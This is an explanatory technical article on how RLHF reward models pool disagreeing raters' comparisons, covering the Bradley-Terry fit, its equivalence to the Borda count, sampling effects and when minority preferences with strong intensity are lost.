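# How Reward Models Combine Raters Who Disagree, and Whether a Larger Rater Pool Protects Minority Preferences

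## How many raters' comparisons become one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A developer pays raters (also called labelers or annotators) to compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model to many of these comparisons. This second model gives each response a single score, and the developer trains the language model to produce responses that score highly.

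Raters disagree, sometimes because one of them made a mistake and sometimes because they want different things. Developers usually pool all the comparisons anyway, without rater identities, and fit a single set of scores, the pooled reward, to represent all the raters. Whether a larger pool of raters makes this reward fairer to people with uncommon preferences depends on how much of each rater's judgement the fitted scores preserve.

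### From two responses to a trained policy

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) divides the standard procedure into three stages. The developer fine-tunes a language model on good example answers, fits the reward model to comparisons, and then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with higher reward while staying near its starting point. In the mathematics, the language model is a policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability of response $y$ given prompt $x$.

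Something has to connect scores to choices, and the usual link is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the chance of preferring response $a$ to response $b$ is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater is equally likely to prefer either of two responses with equal scores. If one response scores 1 point higher, the rater has a 73% chance of preferring it, and a 2-point lead raises that to 88%. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Sports statisticians have long used it to rank players from their wins and losses. In RLHF, the responses are the players and each comparison is a game.

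Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The scores also impose one consistent order, so they cannot represent a cycle in which $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$. Majority voting can produce such a cycle even when each voter's preferences are consistent. This is the Condorcet paradox, one of the standard difficulties in *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter on combining preferences. In RLHF, unlike in sport, a neural network computes the score from the text of the prompt and the response, so the reward model can also score responses that no rater has seen.

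To fit the network, the developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. This is maximum likelihood, and it amounts to minimizing the pooled loss

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_k, w_k) - r(x_k, l_k)\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons and $w_k$ and $l_k$ are the responses that won and lost comparison $k$. A choice that the current scores already predict with confidence adds little to the loss, and a surprising one adds a lot.

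The reinforcement learning stage then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned model from the first stage. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. As Raheja and Pochhi set out, this problem has an exact solution:

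$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, and the factor $Z(x)$ only makes the resulting probabilities sum to one. Training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows that a given lead in reward counts for more when $\beta$ is smaller.

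Direct preference optimization (DPO) solves the formula for the reward, which gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for all responses to a prompt and so cancels in any comparison. The developer can then train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The logistic loss is the same, so DPO pools raters in the same way.

### Where the rater drops out

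The pooled loss contains prompts, winners and losers. It has no symbol for the person who chose. Take all the comparisons between two particular responses $a$ and $b$, and let $n_a$ be the number of times a rater picked $a$ and $n_b$ the number of times a rater picked $b$. With $\delta$ for the lead of $a$ over $b$ in reward, their whole contribution to the loss is, up to the factor $1/N$,

$$-\,n_a \log \sigma(\delta) \;-\; n_b \log \sigma(-\delta)$$

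The loss for a pair depends on the raters only through $n_a$ and $n_b$, the number of times they chose $a$ and $b$. If no other comparisons affect the pair's rewards, the loss is smallest when $\sigma(\delta)$ equals the fraction of choices that went to $a$, which gives $\delta = \log(n_a/n_b)$. If the raters split 80–20 in favor of $a$, its reward is higher by $\log 4$, or about 1.39.

But an 80–20 split can arise in different ways. Four in five raters may firmly prefer $a$ while one in five firmly prefers $b$, or every rater may mildly prefer $a$ but pick $b$ one time in five, through haste or because the two responses are close. Both pools produce the same tallies, and therefore the same loss and the same rewards, although only the first contains a minority that prefers $b$.

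This ambiguity is a practical one, because raters really are that inconsistent. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, ten participants came back after three days to repeat earlier judgements with their previous choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If each choice independently matches a rater's settled preference with probability $q$, repeated choices agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, and that is 68% when $q$ is 0.8. So wavering alone, at the rate this small sample suggests, could generate the 80–20 split with no minority present. (The assumption of a constant $q$ is crude. Choices that participants had first marked as only "slightly better" were less stable than those marked "much better".)

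The agreement rate between different raters also does not show whether their disagreement comes from a stable minority or from noise. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced its training data. Two random people from a pool with a firm 80–20 division would agree 68% of the time, and so would two people from a pool of waverers with $q = 0.8$. A rate in the low seventies is therefore compatible with a stable minority, noise, or both.

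The pooled reward still reflects the one choice in five that favored $b$, since a unanimous pool would have produced a much larger lead for $a$. Optimizing the policy can remove that influence. If the reference policy gives $a$ and $b$ equal probability and no other response competes, then at $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy produces $b$ 20% of the time, matching its share of the votes. At $\beta = 0.5$ it produces $b$ about 6% of the time, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the odds against $b$ are roughly a million to one. As the penalty approaches zero, the policy converges on always giving the highest-scoring response, an outcome that Raheja and Pochhi, following earlier work by Xiao and colleagues, call preference collapse.

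Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but is not an input to the reward model. This includes the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, information available to the rater but not to the model, and momentary lapses of judgement. For example, Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons in which raters judged helpfulness with comparisons in which they judged harmlessness, and the input to a reward model trained on both does not indicate which quality the rater was judging.

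Formally, each person has a utility $u(a,z)$, which is how much response $a$ is worth to someone with hidden context $z$, including how strongly that person cares. The comparisons reveal only how often $u(a,z)$ exceeds $u(b,z)$ as $z$ varies over the pool. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an invented college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which makes things slightly better for the many and much worse for the students who need the money to attend at all. A mild preference and a desperate one each enter the data as a single choice. (The exact ranking that results follows the Borda count, the average probability that a response is preferred to another from the comparison set.)

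A developer who deletes rater identities may not be able to reconstruct them later. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone do not reveal the hidden types of rater behind them, and that identifying these types requires rankings of three or more responses.

### Four numbers that describe a pool

"More human feedback" can mean more distinct raters (a larger pool size), more comparisons in total, more comparisons per rater, or a larger fraction of all comparisons from one group (a larger group share). *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses 821 judgements from 87 people, an average of just over nine each, whereas InstructGPT relied on a team of about 40 contractors.

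Of these numbers, group share is the one that sets a group's weight in the fit. Sort the comparisons into those from a minority, with group share $s$, and those from everyone else. The pooled loss is then

$$L(r) = (1-s)\,L_{\text{majority}}(r) + s\,L_{\text{minority}}(r)$$

where each term on the right is the average loss on that group's comparisons. Pool size does not occur in it. Three invented pools with the same number of comparisons show how far headcount and weight can come apart.

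| Raters | Minority raters | Comparisons per minority rater | Comparisons per other rater | Total comparisons | Minority's group share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 20% |
| 4,000 | 800 | 10 | 10 | 40,000 | 20% |
| 4,000 | 800 | 5 | 11.25 | 40,000 | 10% |

Increasing the pool from 40 raters to 4,000 doesn't change the minority's weight. That weight halves if the minority's members do less work than the other raters, even though they are still a fifth of the pool. Pool size does affect how closely the hired raters resemble the population, but this is a sampling effect that works through $s$.

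The minority's overall share of comparisons can also be misleading. The minority might supply 20% of all comparisons but none on the prompts where it disagrees with everyone else. According to Stanford's *Aggregation*, the outcome of such training depends on who annotates which pairs, and a developer who assigns prompts by language, expertise or time zone is deciding that, perhaps unintentionally.

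### What it means to protect a minority

A contested pair is two responses that the majority and the minority rank in opposite orders. A developer might take protecting the minority to mean that the reward ranks contested pairs as the minority does. Each response gets only one score, so unless the two scores tie, the reward matches one group's ranking and reverses the other's.

A weaker aim is for the reward to predict the minority's choices accurately. Most pairs may not be contested, since nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to a wrong one. If the groups differ on one pair in ten and raters make no mistakes, a reward that always follows the majority predicts the minority's choices 90% of the time but gets every contested pair wrong. Whether a high accuracy score is evidence of fair treatment therefore depends on how many contested pairs the test contained.

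The aim may instead be for the trained policy to give members of the minority high utility. If some third response suits both groups nearly as well as their favourites, a policy that produces it serves the minority even though the reward still puts $a$ above $b$. Utility can also be low even when prediction is accurate. For example, questions about the Pell Grant might be a tiny part of a test set but matter more to the low-income students than all the rest. The max-min rule targets utility by selecting the policy that gives its worst-off group the highest utility.

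Here, "minority" means the raters who hold the less common preference on a given question. They may or may not belong to one demographic group. In the Pell Grant example, income drives the preference, so the minority is nearly the same as an income group. If raters disagree about whether answers should be short, the minority may be spread across every age, country and income, and a rater in it may well be in the majority on the next prompt. Hiring by demographic quota helps such raters only to the extent that their opinions correlate with their demographics.

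Screening can also remove opinions from a rater pool without changing its recorded demographics. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI chose the InstructGPT raters partly for their agreement with its researchers, with 75% agreement as a soft cutoff. This makes sense if raters are meant to extend the designers' judgement, but much less sense if they are meant to represent the public. The screened raters also agreed with one another no more often than a separate group from the same vendors, hired without the screening test, whose agreement rate was 77.3%.

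OpenAI published those details in 2022, and laboratories now disclose far less about their raters. Human comparisons are still part of training, but the documents from 2025 and 2026 don't show how much the result depends on them. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks, but its section on crowd workers doesn't say how many there are or who they are. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used in reinforcement learning and feedback from users' thumbs buttons, and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions data from vendors and experienced professionals but not comparisons. Cox (2026), in *Inside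 ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. The European Union's AI Act requires these training summaries, and AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which assesses their quality, covers 80 of them. The Anthropic and OpenAI summaries share a set of headings, none of which covers who the raters were. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, from December 2025, Google scores zero on its sources of new human data, its instructions to data workers and its labor practices. It had cited security as a reason to withhold the sources. The scoring criteria come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) and cover data workers' pay, location and protections, so a company could get full marks without publishing its pool size or group shares.

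## Working out which response the pooled reward ranks first

When a dataset contains only two responses to a prompt, the pooled reward gives the higher score to the response that more raters chose. With three or more, a response's single score has to reflect its results against all the others, so a response that most raters prefer to each alternative can rank second.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, their average chance of being preferred to another response. This holds when the developer has unlimited comparisons, so that the recorded proportions equal the true ones, the reward function can give each response any score, and raters compare every pair equally often.

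### Why fitted wins equal observed wins

Fix one prompt, and let $p(a,b)$ be the fraction of choices between $a$ and $b$ that go to $a$, so that $p(b,a) = 1 - p(a,b)$. The pooled loss is then, up to a constant factor,

$$L(r) = -\sum_{a \neq b} p(a,b)\,\log \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big)$$

The sum includes each pair twice, once for each possible winner. To find the best scores, take the derivative with respect to a single score $r(a)$. The derivative of $\log \sigma(t)$ is $1 - \sigma(t)$, and collecting the terms that contain $r(a)$ gives

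$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(a)} = \sum_{c \neq a} \Big[\sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) - p(a,c)\Big]$$

At the minimum this is zero, so

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

The left side is the number of wins that the fitted scores predict for $a$ if it is compared once with every other response. The right side is the average number of wins it actually gets, which we call the win total, $W(a)$. Dividing $W(a)$ by the number of other responses gives the Borda count.

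It remains to show that a higher win total means a higher score. Add ½ to both sides, as if each response also played itself and tied. Since $\sigma(0) = ½$, the equation becomes

$$W(a) + \tfrac{1}{2} = F\big(r(a)\big), \qquad F(t) = \sum_{c} \sigma\big(t - r(c)\big)$$

where the sum now runs over all the responses, including $a$. The function $F$ is the same for every response, and it rises with $t$ because each of its terms does. Therefore $W(a) > W(b)$ exactly when $r(a) > r(b)$, which is the theorem. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a proof along these lines.

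If every rater prefers $a$ to everything else, no finite score for $a$ can reproduce that unanimity, because $\sigma$ never reaches 1, so fitting pushes the score toward infinity. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on squared scores, which guarantees a single finite solution and leaves the Borda order intact.

The mathematics dates to the 18th century, when Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. If each voter's rankings are consistent, $W(a)$ is the average number of points that $a$ receives. According to Halpern and colleagues, the equation that sets fitted wins equal to observed wins goes back to the originators of the Bradley-Terry model, who assumed that a single set of scores had generated the choices. Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) dropped that assumption in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective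 of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* and showed that the Borda count and the Bradley-Terry fit both converge to an optimal ranking under a weaker "low-noise" condition. Siththaranjan and colleagues added hidden context, which allows the proportions $p(a,b)$ to come from people who want different things.

### A majority favorite that finishes second

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A over B over C, and the other 40% rank them B over C over A. The majority prefers A to both B and C. In voting theory, this makes A the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote.

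The win totals give a different order. A wins 0.6 of its comparisons with each rival, for a total of 1.2. B wins 0.4 against A and 1.0 against C, since everyone prefers B to C, and its total is 1.4. C wins 0.4 against A and nothing against B. With C's score set to zero, the fitted scores are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B, so the pooled reward ranks B first.

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first response | Probability under the fitted scores |
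|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted scores are wrong by about 18 percentage points on every pair, but the two errors for each response cancel, as the equation requires. The scores overstate A's chances against C and understate them against B, so they rank B above A even though a majority prefers A to B.

C loses badly, but without it A would win. If the developer removes C from the dataset, the 60–40 split between A and B is all that remains, and A leads by $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. To see what C contributes, write out the gap between the two leaders:

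$$W(A) - W(B) = \big[p(A,B) - p(B,A)\big] + \big[p(A,C) - p(B,C)\big]$$

The first bracket is the head-to-head vote. A rater with a consistent ranking affects the second bracket only by placing C between A and B, because a rater who puts C above or below both adds the same amount to each term. A vote for B over A counts once for itself and once more for each response the rater places between them. Suppose 60 of 100 raters favor A and put nothing between A and B, while the other 40 favor B and put C in between. The votes for A count for 60 in total, and the votes for B count for 80.

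Suppose there are $k$ responses like C, which the minority places between B and A and the majority places below both. Then B, the minority's favorite, finishes first when the minority's group share exceeds $1/(k+2)$. The minority needs more than half with no such responses, more than a third with one, and just over a tenth with eight. Responses that only the majority places between A and B have the opposite effect, and a single one raises the threshold from half to two-thirds. The minority's influence therefore depends on which other responses the raters compare, even when the raters and their proportions stay the same.

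Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favoring broad acceptability over intense or narrow-majority support. That fits the example, where nobody ranks B last and 40% rank A last. So the pooled reward can protect a minority from a response it ranks last, provided the dataset contains other responses that reveal how low the minority ranks it. But the number of responses a rater places between two others is a poor measure of how strongly the rater prefers one to the other. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, one response has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, while a second has a utility of 3 for nearly everyone. When the set includes a third response, the pooled reward ranks the second highest, although the first has majority support and more than twice the average utility.

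Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voters under the Borda count may gain by misreporting their preferences, and raters can do the same. In the 60–40 example, people who favor A could pretend to like C better than B. Each one who does so takes a win from B without changing A's total. If just over a third of the majority do this, B's total falls below A's 1.2 and A ranks first.

### The responses in the comparison set

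Even draws are rarely realistic. In the usual procedure the fine-tuned language model generates the candidate responses, so an answer that the model often produces turns up in many comparisons and a rare one in few. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, restate the theorem for this case. They define a sampling-weighted Borda count,

$$B(a) = \sum_{c} d(c)\,p(a,c)$$

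where $d(c)$ is the probability of drawing response $c$ as a candidate and $p(a,a)$ counts as ½. With enough data, both the reward model and DPO rank responses in this order. The proof is the earlier one with each rival's term multiplied by its sampling probability.

In the three-response example, B ranks first when the developer draws all three responses equally often. If C makes up less than 20% of the draws, A ranks first, even though no rater's preferences have changed.

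The threshold can be much lower. Shirali and colleagues construct a case with two equally large types of user and three responses. The first type values the responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the second values them at 3, 9 and 4. When the third response has a sampling probability of 0.02, the second response ranks highest, but at 0.04 the first response does. Such a small change is enough because users prefer the first response to the second in 49.8% of comparisons, which is almost a tie. The ranking depends on sampling even with unlimited comparisons, so collecting more data does not help.

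They also looked for the effect in real opinions, using a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The four answers, from "very likely" to "not at all likely", served as the responses. They estimated a reward for each answer among Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned neither way. Under even sampling, the Borda count put the third answer first, although each group ranked it only second or third. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability among the answers changed the winner. They chose this question as an illustration, so it does not show how common such reversals are, though they report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

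A language model can phrase one answer in dozens of ways, a complication that elections mostly lack. If C appears as eight paraphrases, the formula $1/(k+2)$ counts them as eight separate responses, and the minority's threshold falls from a third to a tenth. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that the standard fit is not robust to such near-duplicates. The proposed repair weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Eight paraphrases of C then share roughly the weight that one had before. The developer still has to choose a measure of similarity, and that choice affects which response ranks first. For example, an embedding model may treat two answers that differ only in the name of a political party as near-duplicates, even though a rater considers them opposites.

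Developers can also oversample particular pairs, for example by sending closely matched pairs to more raters. The sampling-weighted count then no longer applies, because no single set of response probabilities describes the data. The equation between fitted and observed wins still holds if each pair's term is weighted by that pair's frequency. In the three-response example, A and B tie when raters compare them twice as often as either other pair, and A leads when they compare them more often than that.

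### Comparisons that no single reward can match

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain why the frequency of a pair matters so much. They rewrite the loss as a constant plus a multiple of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\{a,b\}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a,b)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(a)-r(b))\big)\Big]$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observed and fitted probabilities that $a$ wins, and the average weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data. Fitting the reward therefore means finding the Bradley-Terry model closest to the observed proportions, as measured by this weighted average.

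If some set of scores matches all the proportions exactly, every divergence can be zero at once. The weights then make no difference, and uneven sampling does no harm as long as the comparisons connect all the responses. But an exact match is a strong requirement, because log-odds have to add up along a chain of responses. If 60% of choices favor A over B and 60% favor B over C, then about 69% must favor A over C. In the 60–40 example, everyone prefers B to C, so an exact match would require nearly everyone to prefer A to C, and only 60% do.

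Disagreement between groups is a common cause of such failures. Shirali and colleagues prove that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of several, even when each group follows one perfectly. If all raters share the same values and differ only through Bradley-Terry random error, the effect of how responses are sampled disappears in a large dataset. Sampling matters when the pool contains groups with different values, which is also when a minority needs protecting.

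When majority preferences form a cycle, the pooled reward can fail to reflect any of them. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses, each of which beats the next by two-thirds to one-third. Every response has a win total of 1 (two-thirds against one response plus one-third against the other), so the fitted scores are all equal. They predict an even split on each pair, although two-thirds of raters prefer the same response.

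Dong and colleagues also examine what happens when the reward model cannot distinguish some responses. A reward model usually converts a response into a list of numerical features, called its embedding, and computes the score from that. Two responses with the same embedding get the same score, even if raters prefer one to the other. The excess loss, which is the loss beyond what would remain with perfect knowledge of the proportions, splits exactly into two parts. One comes from distinctions that the embedding discards, and the other from disagreements that the embedding preserves but no single score can express. A richer embedding reduces the first part and tends to increase the second. In their experiments on people's preferences among jokes, kinds of sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate embedding size. A larger reward model may therefore distinguish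 a minority's favorite from other responses but still be unable to give it a score that suits both groups.

### Rewards that share parameters

The Borda theorem assumes that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model computes all scores from one set of parameters, so raising one response's score changes others too. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest such model, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. A developer can build one by freezing a language model's embedding and training only a final layer.

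They tested it against two axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers $a$ to $b$, $a$ gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward function can produce that ranking, the fit returns it. The unrestricted fit with even sampling always satisfies the first axiom, because each rater who ranks $a$ above $b$ gives $a$ more Borda points than $b$. It fails the second, as the three-response example shows. Ge and colleagues proved that the linear fit can fail both, with the Bradley-Terry loss and with a wide class of other convex loss functions.

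The construction starts from three responses with two features each: X at (2, 1), Y at (1, 1) and Z at (0, 0). If 60% of raters rank them X, Y, Z and 40% rank them in reverse, the Bradley-Terry fit gives rewards of about 0.54, 0.27 and 0, which corresponds to a weight of 0.27 on the first feature and none on the second. The construction then adds a near-copy of each response, making three clusters. Comparisons between clusters dominate the loss, so the weights barely move. The copy of Z has slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second, so it scores below Z even though every rater prefers it to Z.

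Sharing parameters can therefore make raters lose for reasons unrelated to being outnumbered. Both groups agree about Z and its copy, but their disagreement over X, Y and Z overrides that agreement. The theorem shows that such cases exist, not how often they arise, and most developers train the embedding along with the final layer. However, Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, showed that the failure also occurs with richer kinds of reward function. Dong and colleagues credit the same pair with a remedy that reweights the Bradley-Terry loss to enforce both axioms.

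### When each pair has one rater

The remaining condition is unlimited data. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, the unrestricted fit ranks responses by their Borda count in the recorded choices at any sample size. A small sample only makes those choices a less reliable record of the pool's preferences. In the 60–40 example, A finishes ahead of B by chance about 24% of the time with 10 independent choices on each pair, and about 3% of the time with 100.

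In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the Borda theorem. They prove that if exactly one rater judges each pair of responses, as in many datasets, the fit satisfies pairwise majority consistency and always ranks a Condorcet winner first. They offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice despite failing many of the standard axioms.

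The two theorems are compatible. When each pair is judged only once, every recorded proportion is 0 or 1, and a response's win total is the number of other responses it beat. A response that beat all the others has the highest possible total, so the Borda count ranks it first. Xiao and colleagues' result is the Borda theorem applied to this case, where every comparison is unanimous because only one person judged it.

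Their theorem concerns the majority of recorded choices on a pair, which here is one rater's opinion, rather than the majority of the pool. Suppose the developer assigns each pair in the 60–40 example to a different random rater. A beats both rivals with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. B beats both with probability 40%, since it always beats C. In the other 24% of cases, the three choices form a cycle and the scores tie. So A, the pool's Condorcet winner, is slightly less likely to finish first than B. If one random rater judges all three pairs, A finishes first 60% of the time, and the reward for that prompt follows that person's ranking. InstructGPT's raters worked in much the same way, each ranking between four and nine responses to a prompt.

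Reward models also generalize across prompts, so they can fit the pooled proportions even when only one rater judges each pair. For example, there might be thousands of similar prompts, each with its own versions of A, B and C and one random rater per pair. A network that scores all the versions of A alike, and likewise for B and C, in effect fits the proportions 60%, 60% and 100%. It ranks B first, as the Borda theorem predicts.

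Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority rule "largely incidental" because it results from developers' reluctance to pay for a second rater's choice on each pair. They recommend that developers who do collect several choices per pair replace them with a single label recording the majority's choice. The fitted reward then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent systems already take majority votes in this way, treating disagreement among raters as noise.

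This is a large change for a minority, because only the majority's choice is now recorded on each contested pair. The training data are the same whether the minority is 1% or 49% of raters. In the 60–40 example, A now has two wins, B has one and C has none, so A ranks first, and adding more responses like C cannot change that.

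## Predicting when a minority's strong preferences are lost

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot where 80% of users come from high-income families. These users mildly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, and they outnumber the students who need to hear about it. Most choices therefore go against mentioning the grant, although mentioning it has the higher average utility.

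Many mild preferences don't always outweigh a few strong ones. The Borda count and average utility often rank responses in the same order, and a developer can roughly predict when they will differ.

### Percentiles in place of utilities

The Borda count of a response averages over people and over rival responses. For a single person, it is the fraction of responses in the comparison set that this person values less than $a$, which is $a$'s percentile in that person's own ranking. Averaging over people gives an identity that Siththaranjan and colleagues prove:

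$$\text{Borda}(a) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u(a,z))\big], \qquad \text{average utility}(a) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[u(a,z)\big]$$

Here $F_z(t)$ is the fraction of responses that person $z$ values below $t$, plus half the fraction they value at exactly $t$. The two formulas differ only in that the Borda count converts each person's utility into a percentile before averaging.

For the college chatbot, suppose high-income students put an answer about the Pell Grant at the 30th percentile and low-income students put it at the 100th. The grant answer's Borda count is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.44. An answer about campus visits that everyone puts at the 60th percentile has a Borda count of 0.60 and ranks higher. It would still rank higher if low-income students valued the grant answer a thousand times more than the next best one, because no response can rise above the 100th percentile.

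Percentiles preserve some information about strength within one person's ranking. If a person's utilities are spread evenly between a lowest and a highest value, the percentile rises in proportion to utility. For a population of such people, the Borda count is average utility after rescaling everyone's utilities to the same range. If the utilities follow a bell curve, the same gain in utility raises the percentile less at the extremes. Moving a response from average to one standard deviation above average raises its percentile from 50 to 84, but moving it from two standard deviations above to three raises it only from 97.7 to 99.9.

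Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove a condition under which the pooled reward ranks responses by average utility. Each person's utility for a response can be written as the population average plus a personal deviation. The two rankings agree if the deviations for all responses are independent draws from the same distribution, and that distribution allows arbitrarily small differences between them. A response with a higher average then has better odds against every rival, because the deviations are distributed the same way for every response. Normal and uniform distributions both qualify.

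The condition fits momentary errors better than a minority's preferences. Independence means that a person's unusual liking for one response doesn't predict what else they will like. But a student who needs financial aid will probably value most answers about aid more than other students do. That student's preferences also deviate more from other students' on answers about aid than on answers about campus visits, so the deviations don't share one distribution.

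### How inconsistent choices convey intensity

The percentile identity assumes that each choice follows exactly from the person's utility at that moment. If raters have settled preferences but sometimes choose against them in error, the pooled reward can partly reflect how strong those preferences are. Suppose each rater chooses by an individual Bradley-Terry model. A rater with a utility gap of 0.2 between two responses picks the preferred one 55% of the time, and a rater with a gap of 4 picks it 98% of the time.

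If 80% of raters prefer $a$ with a gap of $g$ and 20% prefer $b$ with a gap of $G$, the fraction of pooled choices that go to $a$ is

$$p(a,b) = 0.8\,\sigma(g) + 0.2\,\sigma(-G)$$

| Majority's gap | Minority's gap | Pooled win rate of $a$ | Lead of $a$ in pooled reward | Lead of $a$ in average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.44 | −0.23 | −0.64 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.59 | +0.36 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.58 | +0.34 | −1.2 |
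| 1 | 100 | 0.58 | +0.34 | −19.2 |

When the majority's gap is 0.2 and the minority's is 4, the minority's response wins even though the majority outnumbers the minority four to one. Members of the majority choose almost at random, so most of their votes cancel out. When the gaps are 1 and 10, the majority's response wins, even though average utility favors the minority's response by 1.2. Raising the minority's gap from 10 to 100 has almost no effect, because its members already choose $b$ more than 99.99% of the time.

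A group's influence on the outcome is its share multiplied by how far its members' consistency exceeds that of a coin toss. If the minority's group share is $s$, then $a$ wins most of the pooled choices when

$$(1-s)\big[\sigma(g) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big] > s\big[\sigma(G) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big]$$

The bracket on the right cannot exceed ½, however large $G$ becomes. So once the majority's gap passes $-\log(1-2s)$, the minority cannot change the result, however strong its preference. For a 20% minority this limit is 0.51, meaning the majority picks its preferred response 62.5% of the time. The limit is 1.61 for a 40% minority, 0.22 for a 10% minority and 0.02 for a 1% minority.

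A case in the appendix to Shirali and colleagues' paper is well past the limit. In it, 90% of users prefer one response by 0.5, while the other 10% find it offensive and prefer the alternative by 10.5. The offensive response wins 56% of the choices, and it would still win if the 10% found it a hundred times worse.

A developer can check whether this limit applies by asking raters to repeat some comparisons. The repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were consistent with raters who follow their settled preference 80% of the time. If a majority is that consistent on a contested pair, and the dataset contains only those two responses, a minority smaller than 37.5% cannot prevail. The sample was too small to establish what is typical, but it suggests that many minorities with strong preferences are too small for the strength of those preferences to help them.

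If raters never err, their choices split 80–20 regardless of how strong their preferences are, and the majority wins. More careful judgement can therefore hurt a minority with strong preferences. If the raters in the table's first row became three times as sensitive to differences in utility, their gaps would grow to 0.6 and 12. The majority's response would then win 52% of the choices instead of 44%, even though the raters' preferences and their relative strengths would be unchanged.

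Only errors that become rarer as the gap grows carry this information. If haste makes every rater pick the wrong response one time in five, whatever the size of the gap, $a$ wins 68% of the choices and the gaps again make no difference. Real errors are probably a mixture of both kinds, though the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* wavered more over their milder preferences.

None of this depends on pool size, since a larger pool with the same proportions has the same expected win rates.

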